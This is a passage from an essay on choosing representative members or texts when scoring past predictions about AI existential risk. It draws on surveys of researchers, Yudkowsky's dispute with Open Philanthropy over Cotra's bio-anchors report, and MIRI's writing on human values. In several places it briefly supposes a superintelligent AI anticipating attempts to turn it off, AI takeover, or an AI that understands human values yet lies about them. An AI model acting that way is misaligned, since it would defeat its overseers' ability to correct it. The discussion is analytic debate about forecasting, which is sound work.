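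The selection form is now usually called the weak man. The critic defeats the weakest of the opponents' actual arguments, then draws a conclusion about the opponents as a whole. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed an AI extinction scenario by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. A pessimist could quote him word for word and reply that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion would anticipate the attempt. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly that reply, but it also discusses the chances to intervene before anyone builds such a system. A pessimist who rebutted only Schmidt and then announced that the optimists had no answer would be attacking a weak man. Schmidt is also a poor guide to what optimists later believed, since by 2023 he was calling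 AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of malicious use.

Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) covers two further cases. One is the hollow man, in which the critic invents a silly position, assigns it to a vaguely defined opponent, and refutes it. The usual sign is a phrase such as "some say". Pinker came close to this in a passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote, where he advised people not to build an evil, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" that was always on and tamper-proof. Bostrom and Russell worried instead about a capable machine that pursues a badly specified goal without any malice, built by people who expect it to be useful. Pinker's remark becomes a hollow man only if a reader takes it as an answer to what the pessimists predicted.

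In an iron man, the reverse of a straw man, someone replaces a poor argument with a better one and presents the better one as the original. Aikin and Casey give the example of Eric Cantor, a Republican politician who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that income tax rates were much lower by 1986 than when Reagan took office, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. Cantor had not made that argument, and the interviewer had been right about the claim he did make, so the blogger misrepresented her argument by improving his.

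The same thing could easily happen to Schmidt's remark. Swoboda and colleagues use it, Pinker's sentence and a longer 2023 article to construct a formal argument with five "checkpoints" at which people could stop a dangerous AI, including declining to build it, keeping control of the resources it needs, and not automating the whole economy. The reconstruction is legitimate because they state that they are not attributing the premises to anyone and care little about interpreting the sources accurately. But if a later reader credited Schmidt with all five checkpoints, anyone who had criticised his actual words in 2016 would seem to have missed the point.

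Aikin and Casey offer four rough tests for a bad iron man:

- The argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after repair.
- Repairing it takes more time than is available, and clearer issues are waiting.
- Answering this speaker will encourage more bad arguments.
- The repaired version makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

The last of these should matter most to someone judging old predictions, because the first three are about managing a live discussion, and a reader in 2026 has plenty of time to study a text from 2016.

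Strengthening an argument can also remove its prediction. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the claim that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so that reducing those failings would reduce the danger. They suggest a counterexample in which many researchers each act sensibly but their combined results are dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but then practically any harm from any technology comes from human failings, and the claim is trivially true. Readers can at least see this change when they follow the argument, whereas in a list of forecasts the claim would look like a successful prediction.

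None of these moves is always a fallacy. Aikin and Casey think it is useful to refute a bad argument that many people hold, but they object when a critic uses the refutation to end the discussion or make the other side look incompetent. In a later chapter, *Straw man* (2017), they note that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct representation. This is manageable for one author with a published argument, but harder for a camp, because people disagree about how to represent the camp correctly.

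### Objections to being improved

Steelmanning means answering the best form of an argument, even one its author did not give. Several people have asked others not to do this to their views. Rob Bensinger of MIRI collected their complaints and his own in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky thought that an attempted steelman is usually weaker than the argument it replaces.

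Bensinger objected that what a person believes is a factual question. Replacing someone's mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's actions harder to understand. He preferred the Ideological Turing Test, a term coined by the economist Bryan Caplan, which you pass by stating an opponent's view as clearly and persuasively as the opponent can. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* took the opposite side. A commenter on Bensinger's essay gave a good reason to take that side: when one philosophy paper criticises another, the reader mainly wants to know whether the conclusions are correct, so if a good argument lies close to a bad one, the critic should find it.

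Tristan and Bouchard disagreed about Yudkowsky and Soares's book because of the same difference between testing an argument and judging a track record. A reader who wants to know whether Karnofsky predicted something needs his actual view, because improving that view changes the evidence.

### Three meanings of "typical"

Scoring the typical member avoids that problem but raises another, because "typical" has at least three meanings. It can refer to the median member, the person in the middle when everyone in the camp is lined up by how likely they think some event is. It can refer to the most-read text, or to the most-repeated claim. For the pre-2020 pessimists, these probably select different things:

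| Meaning of "typical" | What it probably selects | What that implies about a sudden jump in AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Median member | A survey answer, if anyone ran a survey | One possibility among several |
| Most-read text | *Superintelligence* | A jump is likely |
| Most-repeated claim | An AI that maximizes a badly chosen goal is dangerous | Nothing by itself |

The best evidence on the first row comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). The survey was sent to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. One was the sudden takeover by a single system described in *Superintelligence*. Each of the five named scenarios received a median probability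 between 10% and 12.5%, and the middle half of answers for the *Superintelligence* scenario ran from 5% to 20%. The paper notes that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. A reader who relied on the most-discussed text would therefore have attributed to the camp a scenario that its median member thought no more likely than four others.

The highest median, 20%, went to "other scenarios". Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Even a careful choice of texts would miss the unpublished ones.

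Earlier members' views may have been closer to the book's. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents may just have come to expect some other disaster first, rather than to doubt a fast takeoff.

Another possible measure is how often a worry is repeated. Ngo described the danger of maximizing agents as the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field. A long-standing participant objected in the comments that the early writers had other worries, including flaws in human values and competition among several AIs, but did not write about them as clearly or emphasize them as much. This commenter had argued since the early days that a good future depends on answering hard philosophical questions, but Ngo's list did not include that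 argument, and counting repetitions would miss it too.

The most frequently repeated claim may not be a forecast. Swoboda and colleagues picked the three arguments against existential risk that they considered most popular in the media, drawing mostly on sources from 2023 and 2024. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. This is a claim about public attention, so neither the speed of AI progress nor its safety would show whether it was right.

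Finally, the argument that persuades a member may differ from all three. Shah wrote in a comment on Adamczewski's essay that the argument that motivated him most was simply that AI will have a great impact and it is worth some effort to make that impact good. He expected people to cope with gradual alignment failures if they arose, mostly because he had a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems. Many readers would class him with the pessimists because he was doing alignment research, but it would be wrong to attribute a forecast of catastrophe to him.

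### What a survey of members found

Bensinger tried to measure the range of opinion directly in May 2021 and published the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk: MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, in the first question because humanity did too little technical AI safety research, and in the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

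Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those asked. The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent answered 1.9% and 2%, while another answered 98% and 96%. All of them worked on the risk, and anyone who chose one of them to represent the camp could have put its estimate almost anywhere.

Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger later broke down the answers to the second question by organisation. The median was 70% at MIRI and 26% among respondents who named another organisation. Five people are too few to establish MIRI's view, and some of the 17 who gave no affiliation may have worked there too. But the gap is wide enough that a reader who treated MIRI as representative of the field would probably have overstated the field's pessimism.

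Bensinger had misjudged his peers' beliefs in this way himself, although he worked in the field and had discussed his estimate with a colleague elsewhere. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic, permanent loss caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so on the nearest question. If the true share had been 80% and the 19 were a random sample, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim.

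The 19 were not a random sample, however, and about 73 of the 117 people did not answer. That is more than half, so in principle the median of the whole group could be anything. People may also stay silent because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a later AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, which he thought assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Bensinger also acknowledged that his respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high.

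Clarke and colleagues had asked a similar question nine months earlier and found a median of 10%. That was a third of the median for Bensinger's second question, although their question also covered misuse and war. In their survey, only one of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI. Their answer form may also have affected the result, since it offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%. Wording certainly mattered, since one of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the second question but said a narrower reading would bring the figure down to about 15%.

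Bensinger also noticed that people who gave high probabilities left many more substantive comments than people who gave low ones, though he did not know why. If the same is true of essays and forum posts, written texts overrepresent the most worried members, and both the most-read text and the most-repeated claim will be more pessimistic than the median member's view.

Bensinger ran the survey in 2021, so it doesn't show what anyone believed before 2020. By 2021 people had joined and left the field, and those who stayed had seen another year or more of AI progress. The results make it hard to believe that everyone in the camp agreed a couple of years earlier, especially as Ngo had already found at least six arguments for concern in 2019, but they don't show that the 30% figure would have been the same then. Even an identical survey from 2015 wouldn't settle who was right, because nobody can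 yet check whether the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. Scoring a typical member requires forecasts about things that have already happened or failed to happen, such as dates, capabilities and methods, and Bensinger didn't ask about those.

### Choosing the best after the results are in

The strongest version has a problem of its own when someone chooses it late. Imagine a camp of ten authors who each make five yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin. None of them knows anything. For one author, the five predictions can turn out in 32 equally likely ways, of which one has all five right and five have exactly four right. The chance of at least four right is therefore 6/32, or about 19%. The chance that at least one of the ten authors does that well is

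1 − (26/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.87

A defender who looks for the camp's best forecaster after the results are known will thus find someone with at least four correct predictions out of five about 87% of the time. A coin is as likely to be wrong as right, so a hostile critic has the same chance of finding someone with at least four wrong. Both searches succeed in about 76% of such camps, and the defender and the critic can then each publish an accurate article about a member of the same camp.

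A perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because the chance that at least one of the ten gets all five right by luck is about 27%. Luck is much less likely to explain a good record for the whole camp, which has made 50 predictions. The chance of at least 40 being right by luck, the same 80% success rate, is about one in 84,000.

Real authors don't make predictions by flipping coins, and they read one another's work. If all ten had copied the same five predictions, the chance of finding a good record would drop back to 19%, but the camp would have only one independent record. Questions also differ in difficulty, so a fair comparison needs to account for how many people outside the camp got each one right.

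The same trap exists for arguments. A reader who has watched AI improve step by step may find Christiano's 2019 account of a gradual catastrophe stronger than Bostrom's account of a sudden one, without noticing how much the intervening years influenced that judgement. Arguments also improve over time. Ngo later added a note to his 2019 post saying that he now saw most of its arguments for AI danger as facets of a single "second species" argument, which he had developed in a separate report. That report is a good starting point for finding the strongest case today, but a reader who wants to know what Ngo had argued by January 2019 has to use the original list. Judging strength by what people could have known at the time is a partial safeguard, for example by checking which texts the camp's opponents were then working hardest to answer.

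### Matching the method to the question

The strongest version is the right choice for testing an argument, and hindsight does little harm. The reader can repair the argument, combine two authors' versions or use a version from last month, as long as nobody gets credit for a prediction because of the repair. If the repaired argument fails, similar but weaker ones have probably failed too. A critic who refutes an ordinary member's version can't draw that conclusion about the other versions.

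For scoring a group, the typical member is a better choice than the strongest version, and the best of the three meanings of "typical" is the median member. The most-read text mainly reflects its author's reach, and the most-repeated claim gives extra weight to whoever posts most often. Where no survey exists, as is mostly the case before 2020, the nearest substitute is to collect forecasts from many members by a rule fixed in advance and count each person once.

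A camp's score also depends on whether the reader averages its members' forecasts before or after scoring them. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose one member gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. If the reader instead averages the forecasts to 50% and scores that, the camp gets 0.25. Averaging first never gives a worse score than averaging afterwards, and it gives a better one whenever members disagree. A reader who wants to know how far to trust a member of the camp should score people individually, because neither member forecast 50%.

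## Treating a funder's published report as its view

A survey such as Bensinger's shows how much the members of a camp disagree, but not whose opinions shaped its decisions. A reader who cares about decisions can instead treat a group's prediction as the view that guided its spending and publicity, whatever its members thought in private. This rule suits an organisation better than a loose camp, because someone in an organisation has to approve each grant. Like naming an exemplar in advance, it also stops the group's defenders from citing a member who got it right, since a dissenter who never influenced a grant or a publication had little effect on the outside world.

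In December 2025, Yudkowsky applied this rule to Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). He wrote that people kept asking him in private for a critique of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about giving one nobody had had a chance to rebut, so he published its central factual belief and asked insiders to contradict it. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, especially in Oxford, had held bad AI timelines and badly underestimated the chance that superintelligent AI would bring ruin. He also believed that these views had controlled funding, and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

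Yudkowsky chose two reports as exemplars. The one on timelines, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, put the median about 30 years away. The one on risk, Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", in Yudkowsky's account reached about 5% through a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", which means splitting an event into many steps, underestimating the chance of each, and multiplying. With six steps, a 60% chance for each gives just under 5%, while 80% for each gives 26%. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect to face roughly those views when it asked for money. If he remembers correctly, his exemplars are better supported than most, because the group's own staff called them representative.

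His test concerned the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He would change his mind if insiders could show that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely than 10%, had controlled substantial funds, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count internal debate, forum posts by mid-level employees, or public concessions such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He likened these concessions to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that his analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he explained that ChatGPT had changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, so later statements did not show how Open Philanthropy had formed its earlier views.

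### What Cotra's report estimated

Cotra estimated when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI". She started with guesses about how much computation the training would take using 2020 methods, and she based them on biology, which is why people call the report "bio anchors". One anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another was all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quoted her median figures, from about 10²⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations) for the lifetime anchor to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much more developers would spend.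 Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when developers can afford the required computation. Because she was unsure of the requirement, her result was a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. That meant raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in less than four years. Yudkowsky described the report as an estimate for AGI, a different milestone, since AI could match human intellectual work some time before growth became that fast. Barnett, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and gave 2045 as his own median. Another commenter objected to calling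 any of these estimates bad, because neither AGI nor ruin had happened yet.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged the report's headline date no longer plausible and traced most of the error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Using John Crox's comparison of the report with data from 2020 to 2025, he found that Cotra had come close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computing. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. With all three factors combined, AI developers' effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

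Alexander puts the gap at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because she expected spending to run into economic limits. When Crox put the newer data into a 2023 extension of her model, the resulting date was 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative system that nobody has built. This assumption made her error worse, but even 68% a year would have been far too low.

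A reader who scores the report's forecast of spending instead gets a much better result. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that the report had publicly predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while even in 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected far cheaper ones. Alexander compares growth rates, which supports the general forecast but doesn't establish that any particular run cost a billion dollars. So even after a reader chooses one text as representative, the score depends on which sentence they test.

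Some readers valued the method more than the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, commented on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the report was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He then changed the inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people using a method that could produce either 2030 or 2050 didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

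### Published and private views

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that her numbers were still changing and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She asked readers not to spread the key graphs on social media. Eight months later, in May 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an AXRP podcast interview with her, still described the report as a draft. But *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's review of the report, says Open Philanthropy asked her to write it. Open Philanthropy later listed it first under "AI timelines" in a list of its staff's key writings on AI. This makes it hard to dismiss the report as merely one employee's opinion.

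The same list contains a 2022 essay by Cotra titled "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". Its inclusion looks like the promotion of a high-risk view that Yudkowsky had asked to see. But the list also includes work from 2023, so it can't show what Open Philanthropy was promoting before ChatGPT.

A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin, though he said this threw away "tons of detail". He recalled three Open Philanthropy reports relevant to timelines, and only Cotra's had a median of about 30 years. A March 2021 report pointed to a considerably later date, and Tom Davidson's work on takeoff pointed to an earlier one.

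Davidson had extended Cotra's model to include the help that AI would give to AI research, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He published in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. A former grantee who had worked on the model's engineering reported in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Davidson had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and had all but finished the report well before ChatGPT. The grantee added that a big, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed that short timelines had become respectable, reversed its strategy and released a polished report within two months. This is good evidence against what a cynic might suspect, that Open Philanthropy held the work back until the mood changed. It doesn't pass Yudkowsky's test, however, because the report was still private when ChatGPT came out.

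Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied with the range he had published in November 2021, which gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He had added that he could sympathise with someone who put the 2036 figure at 40–50%. He said he had held broadly this view for several years before that. By the time of the dispute, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. His old median was about ten years later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI to take longer.

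Karnofsky wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Commenters at first dated the statement to December, after ChatGPT's release, because they had found it quoted in a later post. Once they had traced the original, one commenter who had doubted the date accepted the statement as "decent-ish data". It contradicts the idea that Open Philanthropy's leadership was confident the risk was below 10%, but the range is so wide that almost no outcome could count against it.

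Yudkowsky suggested the philosopher William MacAskill as an exemplar of the Oxford effective altruists. MacAskill wrote that he had been wrong about timelines but that people shouldn't treat him as representative of the others, and he pointed to his colleague Toby Ord. Ord then shared a record from 2017, when he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, and the middle of those is 2034. These curves are the strongest evidence in the dispute against Yudkowsky's account of Oxford timelines, because they date from the time and Ord reported the late dates along with the early ones. Ord is a weaker counterexample on risk, because his published estimate for AI was 10% and Yudkowsky described the view he was attacking sometimes as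 "below 10%" and sometimes as "10% or lower", which would include his.

| Forecast | Date | Median | Public before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's exercise in Oxford | 2017 | 2034 | No |
| Cotra's report | September 2020 | about 2050 | Yes |
| Karnofsky's post | November 2021 | 2060 | Yes |
| Cotra's personal update | August 2022 | 2040 | Yes |
| Davidson's takeoff report | January 2023, from a 2021 model | 2043 | No |

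The forecasts don't all concern the same milestone, since Ord asked about AGI while Cotra and Karnofsky wrote about transformative AI. Even so, Cotra's update is awkward for Yudkowsky, because she wrote the report he uses as his exemplar and, three months before ChatGPT, had moved her median to 18 years away. He could exclude the update because he had ruled out forum posts by employees, but Cotra had also announced the 2020 report in a forum post. Anyone who treats the report as Open Philanthropy's view and ignores the update needs to show that only the report influenced Open Philanthropy's decisions.

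The table also shows that his cutoff works better for his complaint than for judging the years before 2020. Only Ord's exercise is old enough to help judge those years, and Ord's colleagues did not run Open Philanthropy.

### What a grant reveals about a belief

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that grants show which forecast the funder acted on. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* disputed this. He wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff aimed grants at worlds with early AI and a high risk of misalignment because they thought those worlds were easier to influence. He believed most of its AI safety money had gone to such work. As evidence he cited a 2016 essay by Karnofsky, which he paraphrased as giving AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036. Karnofsky wrote there that without this belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high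 priority.

An example shows why a grant is a poor guide to a forecast. Suppose a funder gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. One grant would do 10 units of good if it arrives that early and none otherwise, while another would do 2 units of good if it arrives later and none if it arrives early. The expected benefits are

0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

so the funder chooses the first grant, although it thinks late arrival four times as likely. It would make the same choice at any probability above one in six. An outsider who knew all these payoffs could infer from the grant only that the funder's probability of early AGI was above 17%. That would be enough to show that short timelines influenced the money, but not to say what the funder predicted.

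Yudkowsky asked whether *people* with short timelines had power, and the commenter answered that the *possibility* of short timelines did. Yudkowsky thought the difference mattered because a funder that mostly expects AI to be distant and survivable, but pays for research just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He blamed both selection and researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered". But the former grantee said an Open Philanthropy employee had once refused to share an opinion with him, so that grantees would not fit their views to it. The refusal shows that at least one employee took the problem seriously, but grantees could still have guessed the funder's opinions from its published reports.

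Karnofsky objected to judging decisions by forecasts. He wrote that a trader can make good decisions about a stock without working out a full probability distribution for its price. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and he had spent considerable time on what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was ten, five or three years away. He also thought that some of what people with short timelines wanted, such as putting more money into alignment research and less effort into policy, would have turned out worse. He was defending his own record, but he was right that someone can forecast badly and still prepare well, or the reverse.

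Reputation can influence grants too. According to one commenter, academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks, and Open Philanthropy feared that associating with it would hurt its own credibility. The commenter said that Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI described any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million as defensible, and that Open Philanthropy chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. If that is accurate, it supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the funder worried about how it looked. It also undermines his rule, because the size of that grant would be weak evidence of when anyone expected AI or how dangerous they thought it was.

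### Who answers for a report

Yudkowsky held that a sponsor was still accountable for a report that wasn't its official view. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that if Open Philanthropy sponsored and cited Cotra's work, this reflected badly on Open Philanthropy, more than on Cotra, because he blamed whoever selects and rewards an opinion more than the person who supplies it. He would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who thought Yudkowsky overstated Open Philanthropy's beliefs but had their direction right, saw the reports as earnest attempts to find the truth and let others examine the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest but replied that there are "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error".

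He is right that a sponsor is responsible for its choice of author and for how it advertises the result. But if sponsorship alone made a report the sponsor's prediction, Open Philanthropy would have predicted three different dates at once, namely Cotra's, a later one published in March 2021, and Davidson's earlier one. A reader needs evidence that decision-makers relied on one of these dates before treating it as Open Philanthropy's view, and the best evidence Yudkowsky offered was what staff had told him in conversation.

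Another piece of Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't meet his own requirement that only opinions from before ChatGPT count. He cited an essay contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to change its mind about AI, and said that all the prize money had gone to essays arguing for later AI or lower risk. But Open Philanthropy announced the winners in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

Critics such as Garfinkel and Barnett had treated Yudkowsky as representative of his camp, and now he was choosing representatives for a group he disagreed with. People raised much the same objections that others had raised in defense of him or his camp. They said that the author's colleagues held other views, that she had since changed her mind, and that he had passed over better work. He had anticipated the first objection, arguing that an observer can learn little about what a large group does from its tolerance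 of dissent. By the same argument, his own 2001 forecast is strongly representative of the early MIRI, which acted on it.

One commenter also inferred a median date of 2028 to 2030 for Yudkowsky from the 2022 kindergarten tweet and a 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The commenter admitted that both were partly jokes. He thought Yudkowsky would have done better than Cotra if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrived before 2037, and worse if it arrived later. He put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at about 55%. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had called Cotra's timelines too long only to answer anyone who insisted on a direction.

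His procedure was still better than Garfinkel's in one respect. Before publishing the critique that depended on his exemplars, he named them, explained why he chose them and described what would change his mind.

### Records that could settle the dispute

Open Philanthropy's public grant database doesn't show whether the funder shares the views in a report it published. For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) spent a few hours sorting the grants by topic and found $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Those figures don't reveal when Open Philanthropy expects AGI, because a funder might pay for evaluations whether it expected AGI in five years or thirty.

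Internal grant write-ups from before ChatGPT would be much more informative. Readers who had not seen the funder's forecasts could judge whether each grant would have been a sensible use of money if AGI were more than 30 years away and the risk of ruin were below 10%. If most of the money went to grants that failed this test, the funder was acting on the possibility of earlier or more dangerous AI. Readers would also need the rejected applications, because a view can control funding by leading the funder to turn applications down. To find out whether people with such views had power, they would need dated forecasts from the staff who approved the grants.

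Published texts can't substitute for those forecasts, because people don't decide at random what to keep private. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, because they feared convincing others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If people with short timelines were more likely to keep quiet, the published record makes the group's timelines look longer than they were.

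Recollections from 2025 may err in the opposite direction, since people who have watched AI advance quickly can easily come to believe they expected it. MacAskill's recollection that close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10–20 years in 2017 could be wrong for this reason. Ord's curves don't have this problem because his colleagues drew them at the time.

A reader of the 2018 anecdote wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and publishing it lets the author keep the document private and prove later that it existed at the time. This would work only if authors also announced how many forecasts they had hashed and eventually revealed them all. Otherwise, someone could hash ten conflicting forecasts and show only the one that came true.

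## Which MIRI texts show what it predicted about human values

Much of the best evidence about Open Philanthropy's timelines is still private, whereas MIRI's researchers discussed human values in essays, talks and papers for a decade. People who have read this material still disagree about what MIRI predicted, so anyone who chooses MIRI as the exemplar also has to choose which of its texts to use.

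The disagreement sharpened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Because GPT-4 usually did what users meant and answered everyday moral questions sensibly, some people concluded that MIRI had exaggerated how hard alignment would be. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a capable AI to know what people want, and had worried that it wouldn't care. On 5 October 2023 Barnett, who would later co-write the essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued in a forum post that this reply was incomplete.

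### Understanding, specifying and pursuing

Barnett's argument depends on separating three things that MIRI might have predicted:

- Understanding: AI would fail to grasp what people value.
- Specifying: people would find it hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones.
- Pursuing: people would find it hard to make an AI aim for the good outcomes.

He said more than once that he did not attribute the claim about understanding to MIRI, and he later added a warning to that effect at the top of the post. Everyone agreed that MIRI held the claim about pursuing, so the dispute is about whether it also held the claim about specifying.

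An AI could understand people's values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, and engineers could then do nothing with its knowledge. To specify human values, engineers need something that takes a description of an outcome and returns a verdict they can use, for example as a reward in training. Barnett's standard was that these verdicts should match an ordinary person's judgement, and he thought GPT-4 was close to meeting it, at least in text. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had solved alignment. He concluded that MIRI had expected specifying human values and getting an AI to pursue them to be separate difficulties, and that it should become somewhat more hopeful because specifying them now looked easier.

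One commenter explained the idea by imagining that someone in 2000 had handed you 100 lines of code that perfectly specified human values. You would still have to make a superintelligent AI act on those values, but you would no longer have to specify them. The commenter thought GPT-4 contained a much longer and less perfect program of this kind. Barnett accepted most of this summary, though he later said he cared less about whether human values are simple than about having a version of them that developers can use.

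Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, the three people Barnett had named, all replied, and Barnett complained that all three had answered the claim about understanding. Yudkowsky wrote that if "clever textual close reading" seemed to show that he had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding humans, the reader had made a mistake somewhere. Another commenter admitted that his eyes had glazed over the paragraph in which Barnett drew his distinction. Barnett then acknowledged that he had added that paragraph after his critics replied, although the version they answered already made the point more briefly. A year later he thought that his wording had been careless and that people had misread him in a predictable direction. Readers disagreed within days about what a new post meant, even though its author was there to answer questions, so nobody should be very confident in a quick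 reading of an essay from 2007.

### The texts Barnett relied on

Barnett's main texts date from November 2007 to 2017. The earliest, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes a device that grants wishes with terrible results. The latest is a talk by Soares.

| Text | Date | What Barnett took from it | What MIRI's side answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's story about wishes | November 2007 | A safe wish must contain all the judgements a person would make | The story concerns what an AI must want |
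| Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care" | September 2013 | An AI would maximize exactly the goal it was given, against its makers' intentions | Bensinger had not yet joined MIRI, and now rejects parts of it |
| MIRI's technical agenda | 2014 (Barnett used a 2017 version) | Writing out people's intentions in full is implausible | Understanding those intentions is not enough |
| Yudkowsky's talk on why alignment is hard | 2016 | Programmers choose the wrong goal, with disastrous results | The AI in the talk understands English and its programmers |
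| Soares's paper on value learning | 2016 | Extracting preferences from a model of a human is hard | An AI may understand its designers and still not act as they intended |
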